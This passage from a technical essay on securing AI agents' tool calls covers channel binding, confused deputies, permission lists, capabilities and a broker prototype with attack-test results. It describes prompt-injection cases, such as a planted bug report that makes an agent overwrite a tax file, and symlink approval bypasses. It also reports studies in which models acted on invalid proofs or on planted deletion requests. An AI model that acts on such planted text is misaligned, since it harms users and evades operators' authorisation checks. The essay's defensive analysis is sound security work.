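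*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) outlines a design that identifies the channel by a value exported from the TLS 1.3 connection. After the handshake, both ends can derive the same value from their shared secrets, and a different connection gives a different value. Using such a value to tie a credential to its connection is called channel binding.

In Grimlock, each agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is designed to keep its memory private from the host. A guard program on each host handles all of the agents' network traffic. Suppose the agent and the runtime are on different hosts:

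1. The agent opens an ordinary connection. eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, redirects it to the local guard, so the agent can't bypass the guard.
2. The local guard and the guard on the runtime's host complete a normal TLS 1.3 handshake.
3. Both guards compute `cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)`. The context `ctx` includes a fresh nonce, the intended audience and the requested scope, such as writing under `config/`.
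4. The responding guard returns attestation evidence that contains a commitment to H(cb), the hash of this value.
5. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a short-lived scope token tied to the same connection.
6. The receiving guard checks the attestation result and the token's scope, audience, expiry and channel binding. Only then does it release the agent's request to its destination.

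To read or change traffic between the guards, an attacker has to maintain a separate TLS connection with each one. The genuine responder commits to the value from its connection with the attacker, but the other guard expects the value from a different connection, so it rejects the relayed evidence. A stolen scope token also fails on a new connection. If the attacker only forwards the encrypted bytes, the guards share a single connection, and the attacker can't read or change its contents.

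Only the receiving guard can verify the channel-binding proof. If the runtime forwarded `cb` to the executor, the executor would have to trust the runtime about the value, because it wasn't an end of that TLS connection and couldn't recompute `cb`. Channel binding therefore protects the HTTP hop, but the executor still needs a forwarded signature to check the agent's request for itself.

Attestation also doesn't show what the agent has read. An agent that has read a planted instruction may produce the same evidence as before, because its program hasn't changed. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, similarly warn that successful attestation isn't enough to show that an agent remains under effective control.

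Wu and colleagues report no measurements of Grimlock's added delay or its resistance to attacks in their two-page paper, and they don't specify the format of the scope token. There is better evidence for their decision to perform attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a protocol analysis tool, to examine seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake. These used the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value exported early, or combinations of them. None tied the evidence securely to the key that protects application data.

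Binding to the server's public key, for example, fails if the private key leaks. Sardar (2026) shows in another presentation that an attacker with that key can pose as the genuine agent by combining the key with evidence from that agent.

The flaw affected working software. A vulnerability record published in March 2026 gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and in September Privasys, one of the affected vendors, moved two of its implementations to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues advocate that approach, and the IETF has not endorsed their draft. But a peer-reviewed conference has accepted the underlying analysis, and several vendors have confirmed flaws in their products. The analysis covers only connections where the server alone authenticates itself, whereas Grimlock's guards authenticate each other.

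### What can replace the exported value on a Unix socket

A Unix socket has no handshake secrets from which to export a value. A private socket pair needs no substitute for that value, because the kernel keeps the connection separate from all others. Lampson and colleagues encrypted traffic between machines but not between processes on the same machine. They had to trust each machine's operating system anyway, so encrypting between processes wouldn't have reduced the software they depended on.

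On a socket with a path, the runtime and the executor can each send a random value when the connection opens, and include both in every token:

```
binding = SHA-256(enc("exec-socket") enc(runtime nonce) enc(executor nonce))
```

A token copied to a later connection then fails because the executor has chosen a new nonce. But the new nonce doesn't stop a live relay, which can pass both nonces along so that the two ends compute the same binding.

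To detect the relay, the runtime can include in its message the user number that the kernel reports for its peer, and protect the whole message with a key the relay doesn't have. If the executor runs as user 990 and the message contains 991, the runtime is connected to a different process. Like any check of user numbers, this fails if the relay runs under the executor's account, and it can raise false alarms across user namespaces.

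The runtime and the executor can also run TLS over the Unix socket, since TLS only needs a connection that delivers bytes reliably and in order. Both ends can then export a value as Grimlock's guards do. They would need keys, and the executor would be harder to keep small because it would have to include a TLS library. This is probably worthwhile only if an operator needs a bridge to the socket or can't prevent someone from adding one.

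### Testing communication, authorisation and execution separately

The executor's checks would matter less if models reliably refused to act on bad authorisations. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using simulated tasks such as paying a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. They recorded separately who can deliver a message, who can sign an approval and who can request the payment. A model reads the claim and decides whether to request the payment, and a tool checks the signed proof before making it. The model corresponds to the agent in the tax example, and the tool to the executor.

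The tool accepts a proof if it names the right action and object, is recent, and has signatures from a sufficient set of people or programs. Zhu and colleagues created each task in two versions, with the claim true in one and false in the other. The model received the same claim in both and could not check whether it was true. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

| What changed | Tasks and models | Result when the claim was false |
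|---|---|---|
| The route of a message with fixed wording | 120 tasks, four models | None of 27 comparisons met the criterion for a large effect, which required a change of at least 10 points |
| The route, with relays free to rewrite the message | 30 tasks, four models | In one authorisation setting, the share of cases in which the action took place changed by between −33.3 and +6.7 points, depending on the model |
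| The validity of the proof | 48 tasks, four models | Two models often requested the action with an invalid proof, but the tool never carried it out |
| The number of compromised signers | 80 tasks, one model | The action took place in 0% of cases with too few compromised signers and 100% with enough |

With invalid proofs, Llama 4 Maverick requested the action in 54.2 per cent of cases, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 0.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 never requested it. The tool rejected every invalid proof, as Zhu and colleagues had programmed it to do, so the request rates are more informative. They show that some models would have acted on an invalid proof about half the time if nothing else had checked it.

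The signer experiment is weaker evidence. Only Llama qualified, partly because the entry test required particular behaviour. The test excluded two other models that had answered in the correct format. Zhu and colleagues also tried an experiment covering the whole path from message to action, but left it out of their results after finding that intermediate agents had produced wrongly formatted messages.

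The authority cut is the smallest number of signers who can authorise an action. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the policy requires two of three signers. The number limits who can create a valid proof of a false claim, but it doesn't predict what a model will request. In an earlier experiment, Nemotron proposed the action in 40 to 50 per cent of false cases even with no compromised signer. Requiring more signatures may also reduce how often models request the action when the claim is true. Claude requested it in only 0.8 per cent of true cases under the two-of-three policy.

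An execution token signed only by the runtime has an authority cut of one, so an attacker who controls the runtime can authorise any write. Requiring the agent's signature as well raises the cut to two, but only if the runtime can't read the agent's key. If the agent is already hostile, the attacker can produce its signature and needs only the runtime's. To add protection in that case, the second signature must come from somewhere else, such as the user's own device.

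## Why a genuine request may still have to be refused

Suppose the executor has made every check described so far. It has a signature made with agent-7's key, a hash that matches the request and a nonce it has never seen. The following argument is then tempting:

1. Agent-7 sent this request.
2. Nobody changed it on the way.
3. It isn't a copy of an earlier request.
4. Therefore, the executor may carry it out.

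The first three statements can be true of a request to write `vat = 0` while the fourth is false. The argument also needs the premise that agent-7 is entitled to take this action on this object now. Agent-7 might have permission to read the tax file but not to overwrite it, or to overwrite it but not `deploy/keys.toml`, or to do both only until the user cancels the task. The signature is valid in all these cases.

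### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler from a directory named SYSX and give it the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. One user gave BILL as the file for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had a licence to write in SYSX.

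According to Hardy, the fault in this story was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Nobody impersonated anyone or altered a message.

Checking file names wouldn't have fixed this. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there, and refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's last written version of the rule for opening a file had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

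An executor can make the same mistake as the compiler. Its account can write anywhere in the project. If it opens whatever path a genuine request names, the kernel checks the executor's permissions instead of the agent's, so the agent in effect gains them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request. All four can hold even when the deputy has correctly identified the user.

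*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who logs in properly and asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

### How planted text gets a valid signature

An attacker who can get text in front of the model doesn't need the agent's key:

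1. A stranger files a bug report claiming that the product is now exempt from tax and that the file should contain `vat = 0`.
2. The user asks the agent to work through the open bug reports.
3. The model reads the report and proposes the overwrite.
4. The agent's ordinary client code builds the request, adds a new nonce and the current time, and has it signed.
5. The runtime and the executor check the signature, the hash and the nonce, and find nothing wrong.

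Neither a separate signing process nor channel binding stops this, because the request comes from the agent's own client over the agent's own connection.

Models follow such text often enough to matter. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19 per cent. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, so they don't show how often real attacks succeed.

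A permission check can stop some of these requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices, but an email in the inbox contains a request for payment. The agent hands the payment to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the sub-agent's tool has a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate its caller but can't detect that text in an email caused the request. If the task had carried the limit, the service could have refused the payment.

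The false bug report is harder to deal with because agent-7 has permission to change the tax file and the user asked it to fix bugs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

### Permission lists held by the executor

One way to supply the missing premise is a list, kept by the executor, of what each caller may do:

| Caller | Action | Object | Limit on the content |
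|---|---|---|---|
| agent-7 | Overwrite | `config/tax.toml` | `vat` and a number from 15 to 27 |
| agent-8 | Read | `docs/` | None |

The best argument for such a list is that it is in one place, outside the agent's reach. An operator can see who may change the tax file, and can delete a row to make the next request fail, without tracking down tokens already issued. The list can also restrict values, so this one would block `vat = 0` regardless of why the agent requested it.

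Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers commonly use to connect models to tools. All three limit which tools a model can call, but none checks the values in each call by default and refuses anything not permitted. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

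Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. It also refused 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and could try again. The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount. These are small tests by the gate's designer, so they are better evidence that the gate works as intended than that it can't be bypassed.

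The list of trusted accounts must not come from a model. If the agent can suggest which accounts to trust, an attacker can plant text that makes it suggest the attacker's own account.

A list also fails if the executor looks up the wrong caller. Tymshare's operating system had rules too, but it applied the compiler's licence to the user's choice of file. An executor that sees only the runtime's user number and applies the runtime's permissions does the same. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting a deputy to what everyone in the chain of delegation may do:

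```
permitted = P(user) ∩ P(agent-7) ∩ P(runtime)
```

This rule stops the salary query because the employee lacks access. It stops `vat = 0` only if at least one party in the chain is restricted in what it can write to the file, since all three are otherwise allowed to write to it. The executor also needs reliable evidence of who is in the chain.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and carries the right to use it. Hardy proposed giving the compiler one capability for its statistics file and having the user supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL couldn't supply a capability for it. The compiler wouldn't need to compare names or decide whose authority applied, because it would write to each file with the capability supplied for that file.

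On Linux, an open file descriptor can serve as a capability. In lecture slides also called *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, for example over a Unix domain socket in an `SCM_RIGHTS` message. Similarly, the launcher could open `config/tax.toml` for writing at the start of the task and send the descriptor to an executor that has no other write access to the project. A request to change `deploy/keys.toml` would then fail even if the executor didn't check it.

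The strongest argument for capabilities is that the executor can't misuse authority it doesn't have. *Capability Myths Demolished* argues that pure capability systems are much better than access lists at limiting programs to the privileges they need and at avoiding confused deputies. It also rejects the common belief that capabilities are irrevocable. Hardy adds that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable list-based ones, but he gave no measurements and was senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, a capability system.

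Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in a formal model that capabilities can't prevent every confused-deputy attack. The problem can return, for example, if the executor holds descriptors for several tasks and each request gives the number of the one to use. The number is then just another name, and anyone who can change it can choose among the executor's authorities. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly says that capabilities solve the classic case of a single call, but that a program in a longer process may hold several unrelated authorities at once. An agent that holds ten capabilities while reading strangers' bug reports is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler.

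Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a capability system for agents that delegate work to other agents. A monitor outside the model keeps a record of each capability:

```
capability = (holder, purpose, data labels, operations, destinations,
              remaining delegations, revoked or not)
```

An agent can pass on a narrower capability but never a broader one, and revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard, which enforces these rules, with a fixed list of permitted destinations. In five tests, a worker tried to send data after the task had been cancelled, and in another five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. The fixed list allowed all ten requests and DelegateGuard refused them all. The comparison somewhat favours capabilities, because a permission list with columns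 for data type and task status could also have refused them.

In a longer test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked data from 38 to 9 out of 45. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that such leaks are unavoidable for any check that ignores a message's content and size. Such a check must treat a secret and a harmless comment alike if they have the same sender, purpose, labels, operation and destination. The proof also covers permission lists of this kind. For the same reason, a check that ignores content can't distinguish `vat = 0` from `vat = 21`.

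Both approaches also depend on whoever grants the permissions. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external address to the initial grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor hadn't changed.

For an executor that serves several agents, a permission list is probably easier to start with, because it can limit content and an operator can inspect it. Descriptors are attractive when the launcher already knows which few files a task needs. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. A designer who combines the two should therefore make sure the executor doesn't keep its broad file access.

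### Valid tokens in the self-arbitration study

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested authentication and permission together in a sandbox where agents could delete files. In the version dated 20 October, every record needs a valid HMAC-SHA256 tag before the model may see it. Every deletion needs a token for a particular directory, which the runtime issues in advance and never shows to the model. Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apart from 150 harmless requests, such as listing files, they were as follows:

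| Trial | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The system rejected all of them before calling the model |
| Validly tagged record asks for a deletion, but no token exists | 150 | The models made 123 attempts, and none succeeded |
| Validly tagged record asks for a deletion outside the token's directory | 108 | All 83 attempts to delete outside the directory failed |
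| Validly tagged record asks for a deletion inside the directory | 42 | The agent deleted files in 31 trials |
| The owner has approved a deletion inside the directory | 150 | The agent deleted files in 120 trials |

The tagged records that asked for deletions represent a case where a trusted program has tagged an attacker's text. The tag correctly identifies the program but gives the text no authority. When the text named a target inside the token's directory, files were deleted in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 80 per cent when the owner wanted the deletion. The token check had no information to distinguish the two cases. A limit on the length of Claude's output prevented some deletions in both. With a higher limit, the rates rose to 86 per cent (36 of 42) and 96 per cent (144 of 150).

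Leong calls this a test of functional correctness, not an estimate of robustness against attackers who adapt. A working tag check rejects every wrong tag, so the 750 rejections show that the code worked on these inputs, but they don't rule out a flaw that nobody tested for. In a separate set of attacks, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check because the program calculated a negative age. Leong then fixed the bug. The 31 deletions aren't a general success rate either, since the 150 trials with tagged requests and a token used only sixteen different texts.

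Leong has also withdrawn the first version's headline claims as originally presented. That version reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected forged authority in 98.7 per cent of responses and obeyed it in 99.3 per cent. The detection figure came from a keyword test that mostly matched negated phrases. When Leong repeated the experiment, two models judging 150 responses didn't agree on a single detection. Another headline claim was that models obeyed 1.21 per cent of varied attacks, but other ways of scoring the same trials give 12.9 or 20.2 per cent. Leong asks readers not to cite the first version for these results, and has retracted its statements about notifying vendors and releasing the code.

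The sandbox results don't depend on the withdrawn claims. But Leong has released no code or data with the new version, so other researchers can't yet check those results.

### Service authentication in Linglong

*Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a system in which a parent service manages the agent's reasoning and child services on other machines carry out its file and shell operations. The parent therefore acts as both agent and runtime, and each child is an executor. Linglong can require clients to authenticate, but once a client has access, there are no permissions or approval steps for individual tools, and there is no sandbox.

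If the false bug report reaches an agent on Linglong, the attacker only has to persuade the model. The parent then calls the child's file tool through its normal, authenticated connection, and the child writes `vat = 0`.

With each call, the parent sends a header that includes the session, the agent and the available tools. Zhang and Jiang state that this header is not authorisation. If the child treated the list of tools as authorisation, the parent could set its own permissions.

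The children can also connect outward to the parent, which is useful behind a firewall. In this arrangement, a child receives the parent's request and repeats it to its own local service. If authentication is on, the child uses a credential that it has issued to itself, so the local service receives a valid credential whoever or whatever prompted the request. This is close to Hardy's compiler, whose licence was valid whichever file the user named.

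Zhang and Jiang acknowledge these gaps and list enforceable tool policies among their priorities. The design may suit one person who runs trusted tasks on their own machines. It seems unsuitable for an agent that reads text from strangers, because only the model's judgement would then prevent a planted instruction from reaching the shell.

### Why the permission check needs authentication

Since a properly authenticated agent can still do so much harm, it may seem pointless to authenticate the channel at all. But a permission list starts with a caller, and the executor has to know which row to use. Suppose the executor takes the caller's name from the request. Agent-8, which may only read `docs/`, can write "agent-7" there and change the tax file. Every caller then effectively has the permissions of all of them:

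```
without authentication:  agent-8 gets  P(agent-7) ∪ P(agent-8) ∪ ...
with authentication:     agent-8 gets  P(agent-8)
```

Linglong shows the same effect on a larger scale. If an operator turns off its authentication, any client that can reach the parent can use the parent's authority, including its access to the children.

DelegateGuard needs authentication too, because its monitor checks that the agent making a request is the capability's holder. The objection is more persuasive for file descriptors, since the executor can use one without identifying the caller. But the launcher must still verify that it is handing the descriptor to the real executor, because a fake one could keep it and write anything through it. A capability sent as text over a network also needs protection, because it is a bearer token unless it is tied to a key.

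## One request checked from arrival to execution

Commey built most of the checks described so far into one working system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), so we can follow a single request all the way through. ZTAC has only one hop, a Unix domain socket between the agent and the broker, because the broker is both runtime and executor. The prototype runs on macOS and has 3,164 lines of trusted Rust code, not counting tests and libraries.

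Each agent runs in its own sandbox, called a cell. A process in the cell can load its program, read its private key and connect to the broker's socket. It can see that a file exists and how large it is, but it can't open the project's files. It has no network access, so even its requests to the model's provider go through the broker.

Suppose the agent wants to write `vat = 21` to `config/tax.toml`. Commey's default rules allow any path they don't mention, so suppose also that the operator has added a rule requiring approval for writes under `config/`. In outline, the agent sends this:

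```
tool:        write file
parameters:  {"path": "config/tax.toml", "content": "vat = 21"}
intent:      "Correct the tax rate, as the user asked"
timestamp:   12:00:00
nonce:       128 random bits
approval:    none yet
signature:   Ed25519, made with this cell's private key
```

Ed25519 is a widely used signature algorithm. The broker handles the request as follows:

1. It verifies the signature and checks that the key is on its list of enrolled keys. A cell's identifier comes from a hash of its public key, so no cell can claim another's identifier without the matching private key.
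2. It checks the timestamp and the nonce, and writes the nonce to a log on disk.
3. It checks that the operator has granted this cell the tool for writing files.
4. It resolves the path to an actual file, following any links on the way, and refuses if the result lies outside the cell's workspace.
5. It applies the path rules to the resolved file. The rule for `config/` requires approval, so the broker stores a pending record and returns its identifier.
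6. A reviewer approves the write. The agent sends the request again with the approval's identifier, a new nonce and a new signature. The broker repeats the earlier steps, checks that the approval fits the result, and marks the approval as used.
7. It adds an authorisation record to its audit log, and only then writes the file.
8. It adds a second record with the outcome, and returns that record's hash and signature to the agent as a receipt.

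The summary shown to the reviewer for a write contains a hash of the new content, and a separate command displays the content. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell whether the write sets `vat = 21` or `vat = 0`. The summary also comes with the agent's stated intent, which a hostile agent can word to persuade the reviewer. The broker never bases a decision on the stated intent.

### Why the steps come in this order

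| Step | What the broker already knows | What could go wrong if the step came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | A holder of an enrolled key sent the request | Anyone who could open the socket could fill the log with invented nonces |
| Tool grant | Which cell is asking, and that this isn't a copy | The broker could look up the wrong cell's permissions |
| Resolution | The cell may use this tool | The broker would search the file system for strangers |
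| Path rules | Which file the request would change | A link with a harmless name could hide a protected file |
| Approval | The rules neither allow the write outright nor forbid it | The reviewer would get prompts about requests that the broker must refuse anyway |
| Execution | This write to this file has permission, and a record of it exists | The file could change without leaving a record |

Parsing has to come before all of this, because the signature covers a canonical form of the request.

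Each step relies on facts that an earlier step established and that must still be true, so the broker handles one request at a time. The programs it starts for an agent can't create further processes, so none of them can still be running and moving files around during a later request. The broker also checks again when it opens the file. It walks down the path one directory at a time and fails if it meets a link, since resolution should have removed them all. For a write, it compares the file it finds with the one it authorised, then replaces it. Another program, such as the developer's editor, could still change something between the comparison and the replacement, and Commey's guarantees don't cover that case.

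*Agent-ZTA* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to one another, uses a similar order. It authenticates the caller and the chain of delegation, checks the limits the chain imposes, reads a snapshot of the current security state, and then decides. It refuses the request if any required part of the snapshot is missing or out of date. Each permission applies to only one request and one snapshot.

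### An approval for one file that opened another

The same path can refer to different files at different times. A symbolic link redirects one path to another, and anyone who can write to the directory containing the link can change its target. A file can also have more than one name, either because someone created a hard link to it or because the file system ignores case, as the usual macOS one does with `.env` and `.ENV`. A rule that protects `.env` by name doesn't protect the file if the agent requests it under a name the rule doesn't cover.

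ZTAC's path rules apply to the resolved path and ignore case. If a file has more than one hard link, the broker can't determine its other names, so the broker requires approval before the agent may read it.

Commey found the same weakness in ZTAC's own approvals. An earlier version tied each approval to the exact parameters of the request, which allowed this:

1. The agent asked to read `cert.txt`, which was a link to a test certificate.
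2. The reviewer saw where the link led and approved the read.
3. The link changed to point to `.env`, a file of passwords.
4. The agent presented the approval. The request still named `cert.txt`, so the approval matched.

The agent's signature was valid, its nonce was new, no parameter had changed, and the reviewer had seen accurate information, so a stronger signature would have made no difference. Commey fixed the flaw by also tying each approval to the resolved file and having the broker resolve the path again when the agent presents the approval. An approval to write the tax file now works once, within ten minutes, for one cell, one file and one exact text.

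A second flaw involved Git commits. After the reviewer approved a commit that fixed a typo, the agent staged a harmful file, and the approval still matched. Approvals for Git commands now also cover the staged changes and the current branch. Commey warns that this isn't enough for commands such as merge and rebase, which depend on parts of the repository that the approval doesn't record.

Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the tests and reviewing the code, and seven were gaps between a name and an object. In one of the seven, the broker inserted a file's name into a sandbox profile without escaping it, so part of the name became a rule. Commey observes that all seven were in checks that the design had treated as internal. Commey built ZTAC around this problem and still made the mistake seven times, so other designers have probably made it too.

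In July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw in commercial AI coding assistants. A symbolic link inside a project could redirect an approved edit to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* lists the affected products as Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Some vendors have since fixed the flaw, according to the OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

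Researchers have studied this problem much less in agents than in operating systems. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), lists only two papers on agents that check something and then act after it has changed. The first, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), tests for the problem with 66 tasks. Its three defences, one of which rewrites the prompt, together reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in agents' runs from 12 to 8 per cent. The gain is modest, which suggests that the program that opens the file is a better place for the check.

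### Effects that the approval does not mention

An approval can name the right command and files and still give a poor idea of what will happen, because one command may start others. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested this on Claude Code with harmless tasks and no attacker. In 9 of 20 runs, an approved commit included an edit that the approval didn't cover, because a script in the repository ran automatically as part of the commit.

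Wang then built an approval token, an HMAC over the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time. The token stopped every case in which a sub-agent used its parent's approval. It stopped only one of the nine unwanted commits, the one where the agent had added a second command to the approved one. In the other eight, all seven fields matched what had been approved. Wang's prototype also kept the HMAC key in a file that the agent's account could read, so a hostile agent could have forged tokens.

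Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approvals with the broad kinds of effect the approved commands then had, such as writing files or using the network. In 40 cases, the approval's explicit fields omitted at least one kind of effect. Knowing what such commands generally do reduced this to 17, and reading the project's configuration as well reduced it to 13. They also proved that if two commands look identical to an automatic policy but call for different decisions, the policy can't guarantee the right decision for both.

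Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a command's effects and include them in the approval. In 17 further workflows, this reduced omitted effects from 10 to 3. ZTAC restricts the effects instead. Every program the broker starts runs in a sandbox without network access, under rules generated from the same policy that the broker applies to direct requests. Git runs with its automatic scripts switched off. Restricting effects seems more dependable than predicting them because the sandbox stops forbidden effects that nobody foresaw, although it also stops some legitimate work.

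### The signed record

The authorisation record for the tax file identifies the cell and the request. It also contains the resolved path, the decision and its reason, and a hash of the parameters. If the broker can't add this record, it doesn't write the file. If it can't add the later record of the outcome, it reports an error, but the file has already changed.

Each record includes the previous record's hash and the broker's signature, so editing or deleting a record breaks the chain from that point on. Cutting records off the end leaves the remaining chain intact, so to detect it an auditor needs a receipt for a removed record, or a copy of its hash, kept outside the log. The broker gives its receipts to the agent, and a hostile agent has no reason to report a missing record, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to another machine. This copy would also help if an attacker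 took over the broker and used its signing key to write a new chain.

Something other than the agent has to keep this record. In the coding agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examined, the agent's own program writes the audit trail as a transcript and can rewrite it in the most permissive mode.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a log backed by storage that doesn't permit changes. Such storage prevents tampering if the storage service is trustworthy, whereas a signed chain only reveals tampering, so an operator might reasonably use both. In Commey's tests, ZTAC's broker didn't force each audit record onto the disk, so a power failure could leave a changed file without its record.

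### The attack tests

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 attacks on a small Python project. The tests checked whether each attack had reached its goal, such as getting a secret to a server, without relying on the broker's report. For comparison, Commey ran the same attacks against a list of permitted tools, both alone and with a sandbox around the commands the agent started. The sandbox was modelled on those in commercial agents. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

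| Class of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching protected files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0, with 5 held for review |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0, with 2 held |
| Leaving files for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0, with 5 held |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2, with 1 held |
| Impersonation, tampering and replay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
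| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, with 1 held |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2, with 14 held |

The two successful attacks sent a disguised secret to an address the agent was allowed to use. The broker scans outgoing requests for recognisable keys, but no list of patterns can cover every disguise.

The allowlist had no approval stage, so it was bound to fail to stop the six attacks on approvals, although many real coding agents do ask for approval. The ten attacks modelled on publicly disclosed incidents make a fairer comparison. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced how these incidents worked but didn't run the affected products.

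Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one at a time:

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval stage | 18 |
| The agent's sandbox | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Applying the rules to the resolved file | 5 |
| Authentication | 3 |
| Freshness checks | 2 |
| Tying approvals to files and repository state | 2 |

These numbers depend on how many attacks of each class Commey wrote, so they don't rank the defences by importance. Authentication and freshness account for only five attacks, but only five in the suite targeted the request protocol. The ten that succeeded without the agent's sandbox were all the attacks in which the agent ignored the broker and acted directly, as we would expect from Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

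The approval stage stops more attacks than any other stage, but nobody has tested how well it would work with real people. When Commey removed this stage, 13 of the 14 attacks that ZTAC had held for review succeeded. In the tests, the reviewer left these requests unanswered, but a tired or hurried person might have approved some of them.

### Costs and limits

A request that does nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication took 3.59 milliseconds on average, mostly to force the nonce to disk, while resolving the request and applying the policy took 0.012 milliseconds. A small file write took 7.1 milliseconds instead of 4.0, and starting Python took 26.4 instead of 8.0. Most users wouldn't notice these delays, because a model usually takes much longer to generate its next action.

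The restrictions on what an agent can do are a bigger drawback. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The allowlist and the command sandbox completed all the operations and workflows. ZTAC failed on workflows that needed a Python virtual environment, a commit of all edited files in one step, or a program to start another program. Many software projects can't be built unless one program can start another.

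Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, and reports that extending the suite kept exposing new aliases. The attacks were scripts, so they didn't adapt to each refusal as a model or a person could, and Commey didn't connect a commercial agent to the broker. The prototype depends on a macOS sandbox interface that Apple has marked as deprecated. A Linux version would need another way to protect individual files, because Landlock can't exclude a file from a directory it has opened to a program. But Commey has published the code, attacks and raw results, so other researchers can rerun the tests and add their own.

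### A list of checks for other systems

Not every system needs all of ZTAC's checks, and a system with two hops needs a few more. The table at the end of this section adds those extra checks and shows when a designer can omit each check.

It also compares the list with guidance from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) advises developers and policy professionals on securing AI systems of any kind. Its page *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* covers communication between a model, its tools and the program that retrieves documents for it. RAND takes six principles from Auxiliobits, a software consultancy: authentication, authorisation, encryption, audit logs, data integrity and zero trust. Zero trust means not trusting a program merely because it is inside the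 network.

| Check | A designer can leave it out if | Covered by RAND? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no way round the channel | Never | Partly, through gateways and isolated networks |
| Each end knows which program is at the other | A trusted launcher joined them with a private socket pair, and neither end shares or relays its connection | Yes, through mutual TLS |
| Nobody on the way can read secrets in the message | The hop stays within one machine and has no relay | Yes |
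| The tag covers every field that affects the outcome, and the intended receiver | The connection itself protects the message all the way to the receiver | Partly, as a general principle |
| The receiver rejects repeated messages, even after a restart | All requests arrive on one protected connection, or a repeat does nothing | No |
| The action happens no more often than the user authorised | Repeating it has no further effect | No |
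| Every program interprets the message in the same way | Only one program parses it | No |
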